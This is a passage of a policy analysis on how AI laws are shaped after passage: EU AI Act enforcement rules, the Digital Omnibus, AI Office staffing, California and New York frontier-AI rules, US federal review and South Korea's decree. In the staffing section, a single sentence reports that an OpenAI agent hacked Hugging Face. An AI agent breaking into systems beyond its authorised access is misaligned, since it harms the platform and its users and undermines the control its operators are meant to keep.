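On 12 October 2026 the Commission published a second set of draft rules, this time for proceedings against AI systems it supervises directly. These are systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). The draft implements Articles 75c and 75d, which the Digital Omnibus added to the AI Act. Comments closed on 9 November, and the Commission planned to adopt the rules by the end of the year.

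The July regulation evidently served as a template for the October draft. Both texts give the Commission five years to impose a fine, restart that period whenever it takes certain investigative steps, and set a normal limit of ten years. The July regulation names four such steps, including requests for information and for model access, while the October draft names six. In April CCIA Europe had asked for a closed list of steps and for a pause instead of a restart. The Commission granted neither, and then applied the same approach to a second group of cases. A company that loses an argument in one consultation may therefore find that the next one starts from that result. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supported the draft but returned to an earlier theme, asking for better protection of third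 parties who give the Commission information.

The depth of inspections is not in dispute in the October draft, because Parliament and the Council put the inspection powers for AI systems in Article 75a of the Act itself. The same article provides for periodic penalty payments, which grow for as long as a company fails to comply. For models, the July regulation mentions such payments but sets no amount or procedure. Uuk asked the Commission to fill this gap, but a new penalty in an implementing act would have met the same objection as interim measures, and the objection would probably have been more justified.

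Narrowing inspections of AI systems would require Parliament and the Council to amend the Act. The list of ways to access a model is easier to change because it is in an implementing act, which the Commission can revise after a committee vote. This lets the Commission add a new testing method quickly when the technology changes, but a future Commission could remove weight access just as quickly.

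### What the comments changed

The changes after the consultation were mostly to numbers, wording and procedural rights. None removed a power from the draft or gave outsiders a way to check how the Commission uses its powers. An extra week to reply makes little difference to the AI Office, whereas giving up weight access would limit every evaluation it carries out. The main law did not require the refusals on transparency, since nothing in Article 92 prevents the Commission from publishing a summary of its test results. The Commission chose to leave this out, and the regulation's recitals give no reason.

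A resemblance between a group's request and the final rules is weak evidence that the group influenced them. On the day the draft appeared, AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, asked for access "necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives", PPC Land reported. The final wording, "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", is very similar. But BSA and the actuaries asked for much the same thing, and a Commission lawyer or a national official on the AI Committee could have proposed it without reading any of these requests.

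The declaration of interests is a better case for outside influence, because Uuk pointed to the matching duty in the panel's rules and the final regulation cites that article. But the Commission wrote both sets of rules and may have noticed the gap itself. The deletion of "and remove" has no obvious source, since CCIA Europe and BSA wanted the whole power deleted. The 14-day minimum may have been an opening offer that officials expected to raise, in which case the lobby gained little that they weren't already prepared to give.

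Readers could use the Commission's committee register to narrow down who asked for each change. Changes between the March draft and the version sent to the AI Committee came after the public comments but before the committee's vote. Later changes probably came from national governments.

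## Delay, rules never adopted, and reopening the law

The Commission's committee register lets outsiders trace how a draft changed before a vote, but it contains nothing about rules the Commission decided not to write. Officials can also be late with the standards and guidance that supervisors rely on, and Parliament and the Council can reopen the main law. All of this happened to the AI Act between the autumn of 2025 and the summer of 2026 without anyone having to vote down a rule.

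### Choosing what to leave for later

In early February 2026 the Commission drew up an internal list of the secondary rules it meant to work on that year, according to Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026), published by the news service MLex. The priorities were the enforcement procedure for general-purpose models, regulatory sandboxes (supervised schemes in which companies test AI before selling it) and the AI Office's role as a supervisor of AI systems. They also included a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The Commission "de-prioritised" the criteria for designating a model as a systemic risk, a method for estimating energy consumption, and codes of practice. It was unclear whether it might still adopt these in 2026.

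The Commission could rank these items because the Act sets no date for them. If the Commission misses a legal deadline for adopting a rule, Parliament or a government can ask the Court of Justice to rule that the Commission has failed to act. They have no such claim when the law only permits the Commission to adopt the rule.

| Item | Place on the list | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement procedure for models | Priority | Commission adopted it on 20 July 2026 |
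| Sandboxes | Priority | Draft before the AI Committee by December 2025, not adopted by 1 April 2026 |
| AI Office's supervision of AI systems | Priority | Draft rules for proceedings published on 12 October 2026 |
| Compute threshold | Priority | Still 10^25 |
| Criteria for systemic risk | De-prioritised | Power remains, with no deadline |
| Method for estimating energy use | De-prioritised | Power remains, with no deadline |
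| Codes of practice | De-prioritised | Legislators deleted the power to approve codes in July 2026 |

The sandbox rules moved slowly even though they were among the priorities. The European Data Protection Supervisor was still commenting on the draft on 6 March, in its *Formal comments on the draft Commission Implementing Regulation* (2026). The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) reports that the Commission had not adopted the rules by 1 April, four months before every member state was supposed to have a sandbox running.

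The order of the list is easy to defend, because the Commission's power to fine model providers started on 2 August and the Commission needed a procedure for using it more urgently than a way to measure electricity. But the Act still requires providers to document the known or estimated energy consumption of their models. Until there is a common method, each provider can choose its own, so the AI Office may end up with figures it cannot compare.

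The systemic-risk criteria matter more for the scientific panel. When the Commission designates a model that falls below the compute threshold, it has to consider criteria listed in an annex to the Act, including the model's size, training data, capability test results, autonomy and number of users. The list is broad enough to use as it stands, so the Commission can still designate models. But the annex does not indicate how much weight each criterion carries, so experts drafting an alert have to guess what would persuade the AI Office.

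The Commission had already proposed in November 2025 that legislators delete its power to approve codes of practice by implementing act, so it had little reason to spend time using it. That power would have let the Commission give a code "general validity" across the EU. The other two de-prioritised powers are still in the Act, and a later Commission could use them.

### How lateness became a reason to amend the law

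Harmonised standards are technical norms that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows them is legally presumed to meet the AI Act requirements they cover. In May 2023 the Commission requested standards for high-risk AI systems, with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, 18 months after the original deadline. The Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models and refers companies to a code of practice, which does not give them the same presumption.

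Legislators had prepared for late standards. Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write common specifications, by implementing act, if the standards bodies miss their deadline. Companies that follow these specifications get the same presumption of conformity as those that follow the standards. The Commission could have started writing specifications in 2025, but none were ready when legislators began discussing a postponement. It had some excuse, because it would have had to produce quickly what the standards bodies had failed to produce in two years. Those bodies might also have slowed down further if they expected the Commission to replace their work.

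The Commission also missed the Act's deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users to see guidelines on EU AI Act interplay*, had reported in October 2025 that guidelines on how the Act fits with data protection, product safety and copyright law would come only around the third quarter of 2026. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, so companies might have had to comply before these guidelines appeared. Bertuzzi noted that this timing added to the pressure on the Commission, which was then considering a pause.

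National governments were also behind. Each had to name a single point of contact, the authority through which the public and other countries' officials can reach its AI supervisors. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only 8 of the 27 had done so. In comments that the Council of the EU (2026) collected in February 2026, one government, apparently Ireland's, asked for a standstill period before the Commission could start infringement proceedings over national supervisory structures, but legislators did not add one to the law.

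The Commission had already made these delays the main justification for amending the Act. In the second recital of its proposal, it attributed a compliance burden "heavier than expected" to the late arrival of standards and national authorities. *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a negotiating document of 8 May, prints the Commission's proposal, both chambers' positions and the draft agreement side by side. The recital's wording is identical in all four, although Parliament and the Council disagreed about much else in the proposal.

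Recital 40, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, attributes the new dates to delays to standards, common specifications, "alternative guidance" and national authorities. The Commission was responsible for the specifications and guidance, and governments were responsible for the authorities, so others were responsible only for the standards.

The European Commission itself made the best argument against the postponement. In its *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), it reminded member states in December 2025 that harmonised standards are voluntary and that companies can comply without them. Late standards therefore made compliance more expensive and less certain, but not impossible. Legislators did rely on cost in recital 40 to justify the postponement, and cost is a serious concern for a small company. A start-up that sells software for screening job applicants would have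 had to work out alone what an "appropriate level of accuracy" means, and a supervisor could have disagreed afterwards. Still, postponing on these grounds gives officials and governments less reason to meet future deadlines.

Some critics think the delay missed the real problem. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and mainly gave Brussels more time.

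### From proposal to force in eight months

The Commission presented the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, and it was published in July 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' post *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The AI Act had taken more than three years to go from proposal to publication.

Under the original proposal, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, would have applied six months after the Commission decided that enough standards or guidance were available, and on 2 December 2027 at the latest. For AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices, the latest date was 2 August 2028. The Commission told governments that its decision would be neither a delegated act nor an implementing act, because it would not amend or supplement the law or set uniform conditions for applying it. Parliament and the Council therefore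 could not have vetoed the decision, and the AI Committee would not have voted on it.

This was less worrying because the Commission could not have delayed the rules past the final dates, only started them earlier. Legislators still dropped the mechanism and fixed both dates. Companies can now plan with certainty, but the rules could not start sooner without another amendment, even if all the standards were ready by early 2027.

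Parliament and the Council settled the text in informal talks before Parliament's vote. The chairs of the two responsible committees then tabled it as a single compromise amendment, number 118, according to a note by the Council of the EU (2026). Parliament adopted it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council had approved it by 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

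The August date probably influenced the bargaining. If the talks had failed, the high-risk rules would have applied without the standards, which many governments and members of Parliament did not want. In the numerical model described earlier, a committee that strongly dislikes the default rule accepts a wider range of drafts. Similarly, a negotiator who wanted changes elsewhere in the Omnibus had to weigh them against the risk of missing the date. The date's influence is hard to prove from the outside, and Parliament did not simply give in. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), Parliament added a ban, absent from the proposal, on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

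The delay is 16 months for stand-alone high-risk systems and a year for AI in regulated products, but its effect will last much longer for some systems. Article 111 of the AI Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly, and legislators moved this cut-off along with the start date. A company that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 can keep selling it without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Developers revise AI products often, so many will probably lose the exemption within a few years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

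The delay also affects provisions that legislators did not change. The Commission explained to member states that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. Article 86 of the AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk systems, is formally in force but has no practical effect yet.

### Four versions of the AI Office

The same amendment gave the AI Office more power. Under the original Act, the Office was already due to supervise, from August 2026, AI systems built by the same company as their underlying general-purpose model. The table compares the changes the Commission, Parliament and the Council each wanted with what they agreed.

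| | Commission, November 2025 | Parliament | Council | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems from the same company as the model | Only the AI Office supervises, except for regulated products | The Office supervises, but not exclusively | Only the Office, with more exceptions | Only the Office, with more exceptions |
| AI in very large platforms and search engines | Only the Office | The Office, but a national authority may act if the Commission has not | Only the Office | Only the Office |
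| Where its enforcement powers are set out | Implementing act | Implementing act | Main law | Main law |
| Tests before a high-risk system goes on sale | Commission runs them and may use outside testers | Outside testers | Outside testers | Outside testers |
| Guarantee of resources | None | Permanent expert staff, with needs assessed by the AI Board | None | "Adequate resources" |
| Duty to promote innovation and competitiveness | None | Yes, along with fundamental rights | None | None |

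The exceptions leave national authorities in charge of AI in critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, policing and border management, and some AI in banks and other financial institutions.

The third row matters most for the Office's long-term position. The Commission had wanted to define the Office's powers over AI systems, including fines, in an implementing act. Parliament left that part of the proposal unchanged, which is curious because it has no vote on implementing acts. The Council put the powers into the main law, although its members' officials would have voted on the implementing act in the AI Committee. One likely reason is that a power to search offices involves the kind of political choice that the Court of Justice reserved for the legislature in its ruling on border patrols. In recital 33, legislators also describe some of the new provisions as specifying "essential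 elements".

As a result, the Commission cannot cut or extend the Office's powers over AI systems through a committee vote. Under the recital, the Office should not rely on a more general power to avoid a specific limit.

According to the text published by the Future of Life Institute, the Office's officials may enter a company's premises in the EU during an inspection, copy its records, question its staff and seal rooms, with help from the police if necessary. They can also order a company to preserve data, accept binding commitments from it, and impose penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses to comply. The Office must publish the decisions in which it finds a breach or makes commitments binding.

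For general-purpose models, the Commission can demand documents and access to the model, but the Act gives it no comparable right to inspect offices. The lack of this right matters less than it might seem, because several leading AI companies do most of their research outside the EU, where officials could not search their premises.

The final law gives the Commission a smaller role in testing than the proposal did. Some high-risk systems must pass tests before they go on sale. The Commission had wanted to organise and carry out these tests, with the option of handing them to notified bodies, which are testing organisations approved by governments. Under the final law it must hand them over, although it can withdraw the task from a body that does it badly. The company seeking approval pays for the tests. This spares the Office work it lacks the staff to do, but its engineers will get less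 practice at examining AI systems.

Parliament failed to secure a power for national authorities to act against platforms when the Commission does nothing. The Office's duty to answer an authority's request within four months, which appears in the document only under the draft agreement, may be a weaker version of that proposal. Parliament did stop the Commission and the Council from deleting a paragraph of Article 69 that requires the Commission to help member states get timely access to the scientific panel's experts.

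Until the high-risk rules apply, the Office can use its new powers over AI systems to enforce the bans and the transparency duties, such as the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine. It cannot yet check whether a platform's AI meets the high-risk requirements on accuracy or human oversight. The Omnibus did not postpone the duties of model providers or their enforcement.

### Powers added, changed and deleted

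The Omnibus also changed what the Commission can settle by secondary rule.

| Subject | Change | Type of act |
|---|---|---|
| AI in products with their own safety rules | Added, with safeguards on the level of protection | Delegated |
| Types of system that notified bodies can assess | Added | Delegated |
| Safety requirements for AI in machinery | Added, under the EU's machinery law | Delegated |
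| Procedure in cases against AI systems | Added, for time limits and access to files | Implementing |
| Sandboxes | Widened to include their governance | Implementing |
| Codes on labelling AI-generated content | Approval power deleted, power to impose common rules kept | Implementing |
| Codes for general-purpose models | Approval power deleted | Implementing |
| Template for companies' monitoring plans | Replaced by non-binding guidance | Was implementing |

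The last row combines all the forms of delay in this section. Companies must monitor high-risk systems after selling them, and the Act ordered the Commission to adopt a binding template for their monitoring plans by 2 February 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed to drop the binding template. Legislators replaced it with guidance, including a voluntary template, due on 2 September 2027. The Commission says that companies had asked for flexibility, and a binding template written with recruitment software in mind may well suit a hospital's diagnostic tool badly. But a national authority with few staff could have compared monitoring plans more quickly if they shared a common format.

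Recital 41 is also misleading about the codes on labelling. According to the recital, legislators amended the article on these codes to remove the Commission's power to adopt implementing acts. But the article, which unlike the recital is binding, still lets the Commission use such an act to impose common rules if it finds a code inadequate. The Omnibus also kept a separate power to set common rules for general-purpose models if a code proves inadequate. The Commission can therefore no longer make a code generally valid, but it can still replace an inadequate one.

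The change on machinery moves a whole product group, robots and other machines with AI safety functions, out of most of the AI Act and into the EU's machinery law. The Commission must add matching AI requirements to that law that apply by 2 August 2028. If the Commission is late again, these machines could temporarily face no specific AI requirements, because legislators did not include a default rule.

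### Who does the work

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement against model providers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Agence Europe reported in the same year that 40 people were working on AI safety. The two counts are close, so they probably cover much the same group. A few days before enforcement began, an OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

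The Office's total staff has roughly reached its planned size. The Commission announced in May 2024 that the Office would employ more than 140 people, and it had about 140 in 2026. But that plan predates the powers legislators added in July 2026, and most of the staff are not evaluators.

In September 2026, eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission in an open letter to increase the number of officials from 36 to 160 by 2030, the target Pour Demain had recommended, according to the Czech news item *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026). That would take about 31 more people a year for four years, in a field where AI companies compete for the same specialists. AI Founders expects that until then the Office will mostly respond to complaints and will not check companies systematically. A month later, the Commission still faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of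 enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

The Commission planned 53 posts for the new work on AI systems, 38 of them for new recruits whom it wanted to pay from the Digital Europe Programme. That estimate dates from the proposal, and the work has changed since then. The extra exceptions and the compulsory use of outside testers should reduce it, while the inclusion of systems from sister companies of the model's developer adds to it. Even if all 53 posts are filled, they are for supervising AI systems and won't directly help the unit that evaluates models. That unit would shrink if it supplied the staff transferred into the posts not meant for new recruits.

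Parliament's version of the law would have required a sufficient number of permanent personnel with in-depth technical expertise. The negotiators cut this to "adequate resources" and moved most of the rest to recital 29, which does not bind the Commission and is subject to the next long-term EU budget, due to start in 2028. Parliament nevertheless presents the commitment as firm in its summary of the vote, reporting that the Commission "will allocate" adequate human, financial and technical resources.

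The binding text gives the Office one new source of money. The Office can reclaim the full cost of its supervision, including staff, from a company that has broken the rules. But it must find a breach first, so this money cannot pay for the staff needed to find it. Fines go to the general EU budget.

### Whether the AI Office should become an agency

The Commission sees no need for a separate agency, because it already enforces other laws and the independence requirements for national authorities do not cover the Office. In December 2025 it also told governments that coordination is easier inside one institution, since it enforces the EU's laws on online platforms and digital markets too. The coordination argument is a good one in the case of chatbots built into search engines, because one product can fall under all of these laws.

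Other reasons for caution do not depend on the Commission's own interests. An agency needs its own founding law, and governments often argue for a long time over where to put a new agency. Since the Meroni case in 1958, the Court of Justice has also restricted how much discretion EU institutions can delegate to outside bodies. An agency might therefore test models and recommend fines while the Commission still made the decisions.

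Critics can reply that this would be an improvement. The people who judged whether a model was dangerous would no longer work for the department that also promotes the industry, and if the Commission ignored their recommendation, it would have to do so openly. An agency would also have its own line in the EU budget, so a cut would be visible. At present, the Commission can leave evaluation posts empty, or move their holders to other work, as a matter of internal management.

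An agency would still face political pressure, because national governments usually sit on the management boards of EU agencies and have their own AI companies to consider. It also would not find evaluators more easily unless it could pay more than the Commission does. The shortage of evaluators is the AI Office's most immediate problem, and a new founding law would take years to ease it.

Parliament's proposal that the AI Board assess the Office's competence and resource needs would have partly addressed the critics' concerns without creating a new agency. National officials would have had to state regularly whether 36 evaluators were enough, and the Commission would have found a low number harder to explain. The negotiators removed the proposed sentence, and it did not reappear in the recital.

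## Rulemaking after AI laws in the United States and South Korea

Under the EU AI Act, a committee of national officials votes on the Commission's draft implementing acts. The United States and South Korea have no such committee for AI rules. Governors, presidents and ministers can still change much of what a law does after it passes, sometimes without needing any formal power to do so.

### California: from "facilitate" to "replace"

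California voters created the California Privacy Protection Agency in 2020 by approving Proposition 24, a ballot measure that amended the state's 2018 privacy law. The agency must write rules on cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decision-making. Proposition 24 lets state legislators amend the law only in ways that serve its purpose, so businesses that want lighter requirements have a better chance of changing the agency's rules than of changing the law.

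A five-member board adopts the rules. The governor appoints two members, including the chair, and the attorney general and the two chambers of the legislature choose the other three. Once the agency formally proposes a rule, it must take public comments, take them again if it changes the text substantially, and finish within a year or start over. The Office of Administrative Law, an executive body, then checks whether the agency had the authority to make the rule and whether the text is necessary and clear, but not whether the rule is good policy.

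The California Privacy Protection Agency published its first draft regulations on automated decisions on 27 November 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Administrative Law adopted regulations under California Consumer Privacy Act*. It began the formal procedure a year later with its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024), and its board narrowed the text in May 2025. The table compares the two versions using the agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, which gives a reason for each change.

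| | Proposal, November 2024 | Final rules, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology covered | Replaces or "substantially facilitates" human decisions | Replaces or "substantially replaces" them |
| Decisions covered | Include insurance, criminal justice and essential goods | Leave these out |
| Targeted advertising | Businesses must assess the risks of profiling people for it | No specific duty |
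| What the agency receives | Shortened risk assessments | The number of assessments, the types of data and a sworn statement |
| After an unfavourable decision | The business must notify the consumer | No such duty |
| Estimated cost of the whole package over ten years | $9.7 billion | $4.8 billion |

The proposal would probably have covered an employer whose manager relies heavily on software that ranks job applicants. The final rules on automated decisions do not, provided the manager understands the output, looks at other relevant information and has the authority to decide differently. A manager who approves every ranking without reading it does not meet these conditions.

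Critics fear that companies will escape the rules by calling their tools advisory, according to LAist's *California regulator weakens AI rules*. The conditions for human review prevent the simplest form of this evasion. But the agency would have to find out what the manager did, and it no longer routinely receives even a shortened risk assessment. It can still demand the full report, which the business must supply within 30 days.

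In a comment on the agency's proposal, 18 California legislators (2025) warned of $3.5 billion in first-year costs and 98,000 lost jobs. According to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Recruited to Fight Privacy Agency's AI Rule* (2025), the lead signer confirmed that the California Chamber of Commerce had drafted the comment.

In April 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom wrote to the board that the agency could meet its obligations "without venturing into areas beyond its mandate". He added that his office had been raising its concerns with the agency's staff for a year. KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He's on Big Tech's Side* revealed the letter to the public.

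Newsom could not vote on the rules or veto them, but about a week later the board voted unanimously for the narrower text. His letter was probably not the only reason. One board member had worried that companies would overwhelm the agency's small staff with lawsuits. The executive director and the board member who had led the drafting, both of whom LAist described as pro-consumer, had recently left. The agency said that it wanted to align its definition with those of other jurisdictions and simplify compliance "at this time", and that it might return to the definition later.

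Agency staff estimated that the changes would cut first-year costs from $834 million to $143 million and exempt 90% of the businesses originally covered. These figures apparently concern only the automated-decision rules. By the agency's final count, those rules cover 5,233 firms, a tenth of the businesses the privacy law covers.

The fall in the package's total cost somewhat overstates what the agency gave up, because part of it comes from a new assumption that all businesses already follow a cybersecurity framework. That assumption shortens the audits, which make up 71% of the remaining cost. After halving the costs, the agency still expected 92,000 lost jobs in the first year, down from 98,000, so the job-loss forecast had been a poor argument against the automated-decision rules in particular.

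The California Privacy Protection Agency's board adopted the rules on 24 July 2025. The state's Department of Finance signed the agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* on 4 September, and the Office of Administrative Law approved the rules on 22 September. The board had already narrowed the draft, so the Office never had to decide whether the broader version exceeded the agency's mandate. Businesses must comply with the rules on automated decisions by 1 January 2027.

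EPIC (2025), a privacy group, wrote that each new version of the rules was weaker than the last, while the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2025) accused the board of ignoring about 400 pages of comments and the governor's suggestions. The record supports EPIC, since the board had granted much of what businesses wanted. But under the remaining rules, people can still opt out of many fully automated decisions about matters such as loans and housing, and can ask how the system reached its result.

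Only the legislature can change the definitions in California's law on the most advanced AI models, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53). The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update this threshold and other definitions. Swapping "facilitate" for "replace" in this law would take a bill, recorded votes in both chambers and the governor's signature. The drawback is that legislators may ignore the department's advice and let the threshold go out of date.

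### New York: amendments as the price of a signature

New York's governor can sign or veto an ordinary bill but cannot amend it. Governors work around this limit with chapter amendments. Before signing, the governor agrees on changes with legislative leaders and records the deal in an approval memorandum. The bill becomes law unchanged, and the legislature passes the changes as a separate bill in its next session. Legislators could break the deal, but they would need the same governor to sign their other bills.

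Governor Kathy Hochul used this procedure for the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which covers developers of the most advanced models. When she signed it in December 2025, she objected that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from another law firm, reports that Hochul signed the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026 and that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

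While the amending bills were pending, Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* based its advice to companies on the memorandum and those bills instead of the text Hochul had signed. The signed text remained law for about three months, though hardly anyone expected it to apply.

The legislature's version of New York's RAISE Act would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendments dropped the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Much of what remains follows California's law. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' required safety frameworks and transparency reports as identical.

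The amendments reduced AI companies' obligations but also created an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, to oversee the law. The original bill had no such office and relied mainly on the attorney general for enforcement. The office can make binding rules, and its duties include running a channel for reports of critical safety incidents.

How much the office can achieve depends partly on rules it has yet to write. Before adopting a rule, it generally has to publish a proposal in the state's official register and take comments for 60 days. Legislators have no vote on the rule and could overturn it only with a new law, which the governor could veto. Hochul complained that the bill was not specific enough, but the final law leaves many of the specifics to the head of the department, whom the governor nominates and the state senate must confirm.

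### Federal rules and the White House

A federal agency in the United States generally has to publish a draft rule, take comments and answer the significant ones before it adopts a final version, which courts can strike down. Under a 1993 executive order, agencies also send important drafts to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a small unit in the White House budget office, before publishing a proposal and again before adopting the final rule.

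OIRA normally has up to 90 days to review a draft rule, and it can ask for changes or return the draft for reconsideration. No statute lets OIRA veto a rule, but agency heads whom the president can dismiss rarely defy it.

OIRA publishes a list of the drafts it is reviewing and of its meetings with outsiders. After publishing the rule, the agency must identify the changes it made at OIRA's request, so outsiders can learn more than they can from the EU's committee register. Talks before the agency formally submits its draft leave no such record.

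Until 2025, independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission did not have to send their rules to OIRA, because Congress had designed them to be partly independent of the president. In February 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14215, which requires them to submit their significant rules, with an exception for the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. It also forbids their staff to advance an interpretation of the law that contradicts the president's or the attorney general's. Legislators could therefore no longer rely on making a future AI regulator an independent commission to insulate it from the White House. A later president could revoke the order.

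Congress can overturn a finished rule, but it usually needs the president's approval. Many American laws once let a single chamber veto an agency's decision, much as the European Parliament can veto a delegated act. The Supreme Court ended this in 1983 in *INS v. Chadha*, holding that such a veto is legislation and so must pass both chambers and go to the president.

Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, both chambers can disapprove a recent rule by simple majority, and the Senate minority cannot filibuster the vote. But presidents seldom sign disapprovals of their own administration's rules, so the procedure works mainly after a change of administration. Congress used it once before 2017, against a rule on workplace injuries such as repetitive strain, and 16 times in 2017 and 2018. After a disapproval, the agency may not issue a substantially similar rule unless Congress passes a new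 law. The EU veto is milder because the Commission can try again with a revised act.

### A technical body without a founding law

These procedures apply to rules that affect the public, and generally not to how a department organises its own offices. The US AI Safety Institute was such an office. The Commerce Department set it up in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and standards, without a law from Congress establishing it.

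In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He did not have to publish a draft, take comments or ask Congress. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) links the new name to the administration's change of policy, and MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the mission statement also changed.

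The center survived, although President Trump had revoked the previous administration's main executive order on AI on his first day in office and Lutnick could have closed the institute as easily as he renamed it. Even without a founding law, an office that does useful technical work can evidently outlast the politicians who created it, but its name, tasks and leadership depend on whoever runs the department.

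Congress controls the center's funding. It appropriated up to $10 million for 2026, according to Roll Call (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the year's funding at about $15 million, including half of a $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernising technology.

Several bills would establish CAISI in law. In February 2026 a Republican and a Democratic senator reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, under which the center would develop voluntary standards with industry. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop. But the draft contained a clause overriding state AI laws, which most Democrats found too broad. Transformer reports that this left the bill with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

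The draft's sponsors then tried to pass parts of it separately. In July, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that one part, on audits and transparency reports for developers of advanced models, had become the FRONTIER Act.

Of the bills on CAISI, the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which the committee approved unanimously in June, made the most progress. It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. It would also rename the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the abbreviation.

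House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that have not become law lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027, so supporters of a founding law for CAISI will probably have to start again. Democrats will then take over the majority, and the technology coalition Chamber of Progress has already asked them to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*).

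Such a law would stop a Commerce Secretary acting alone from abolishing CAISI, but the secretary could still choose a head who cared little for its work or leave posts empty. The EU's AI Office is in a somewhat stronger position because, although its structure rests on a Commission decision, Parliament and the Council have written its tasks into the AI Act.

### South Korea: a decree and a year without fines

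South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act contains few details on the scope of its duties or which companies they apply to, according to an article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Ministry of Science and ICT supplied many of these details in an enforcement decree. In South Korea, a ministry drafts such a decree, the cabinet deliberates on it and the president issues it.

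The National Assembly has no vote on decrees. It can tell the government that a decree departs from the law, and the government must respond but need not change anything. This power is similar to the European Parliament's right of scrutiny over implementing acts. In 2015 the Assembly passed a bill to strengthen its power over decrees, but President Park Geun-hye vetoed it.

The ministry circulated a first version of the decree in September 2025, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. It then took formal comments from 12 November to 22 December, according to the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*. Two days after the comments closed, the government confirmed that it would finalise the decree largely as drafted and rejected calls to suspend the law's duties, according to Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks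 with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*. Officials could hardly have weighed many new arguments in two days, but the decision looks less careless given the earlier consultation, since many companies had probably already made their objections.

South Korea's AI law requires safety measures for AI systems above a certain amount of training compute but leaves the amount to secondary rules. The ministry settled on 10^26 operations, which is ten times the EU threshold and the same figure that California's legislators wrote into their own law. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the draft decree clarified the key thresholds, while a separate ministry notice defined the systems covered, using the compute figure and further criteria based on risk. A ministry can revise a notice without going back to the cabinet, so it could adjust those criteria more quickly than the decree.

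The ministry also announced a grace period of at least a year for fines. Because this is an enforcement practice, the ministry can extend or end it without a new decree. The US International Trade Administration reports that the grace period also covers fact-finding investigations, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life or human-rights violations.

The pause in investigations matters more than the pause in fines. The highest fine under the Act is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is negligible for a large AI company, but the ministry could have used investigations to learn how companies were applying the law in its first year. The Act's duties still apply, and the ministry runs a help desk to explain them to companies that want to comply, so the grace period mostly benefits companies that do not.

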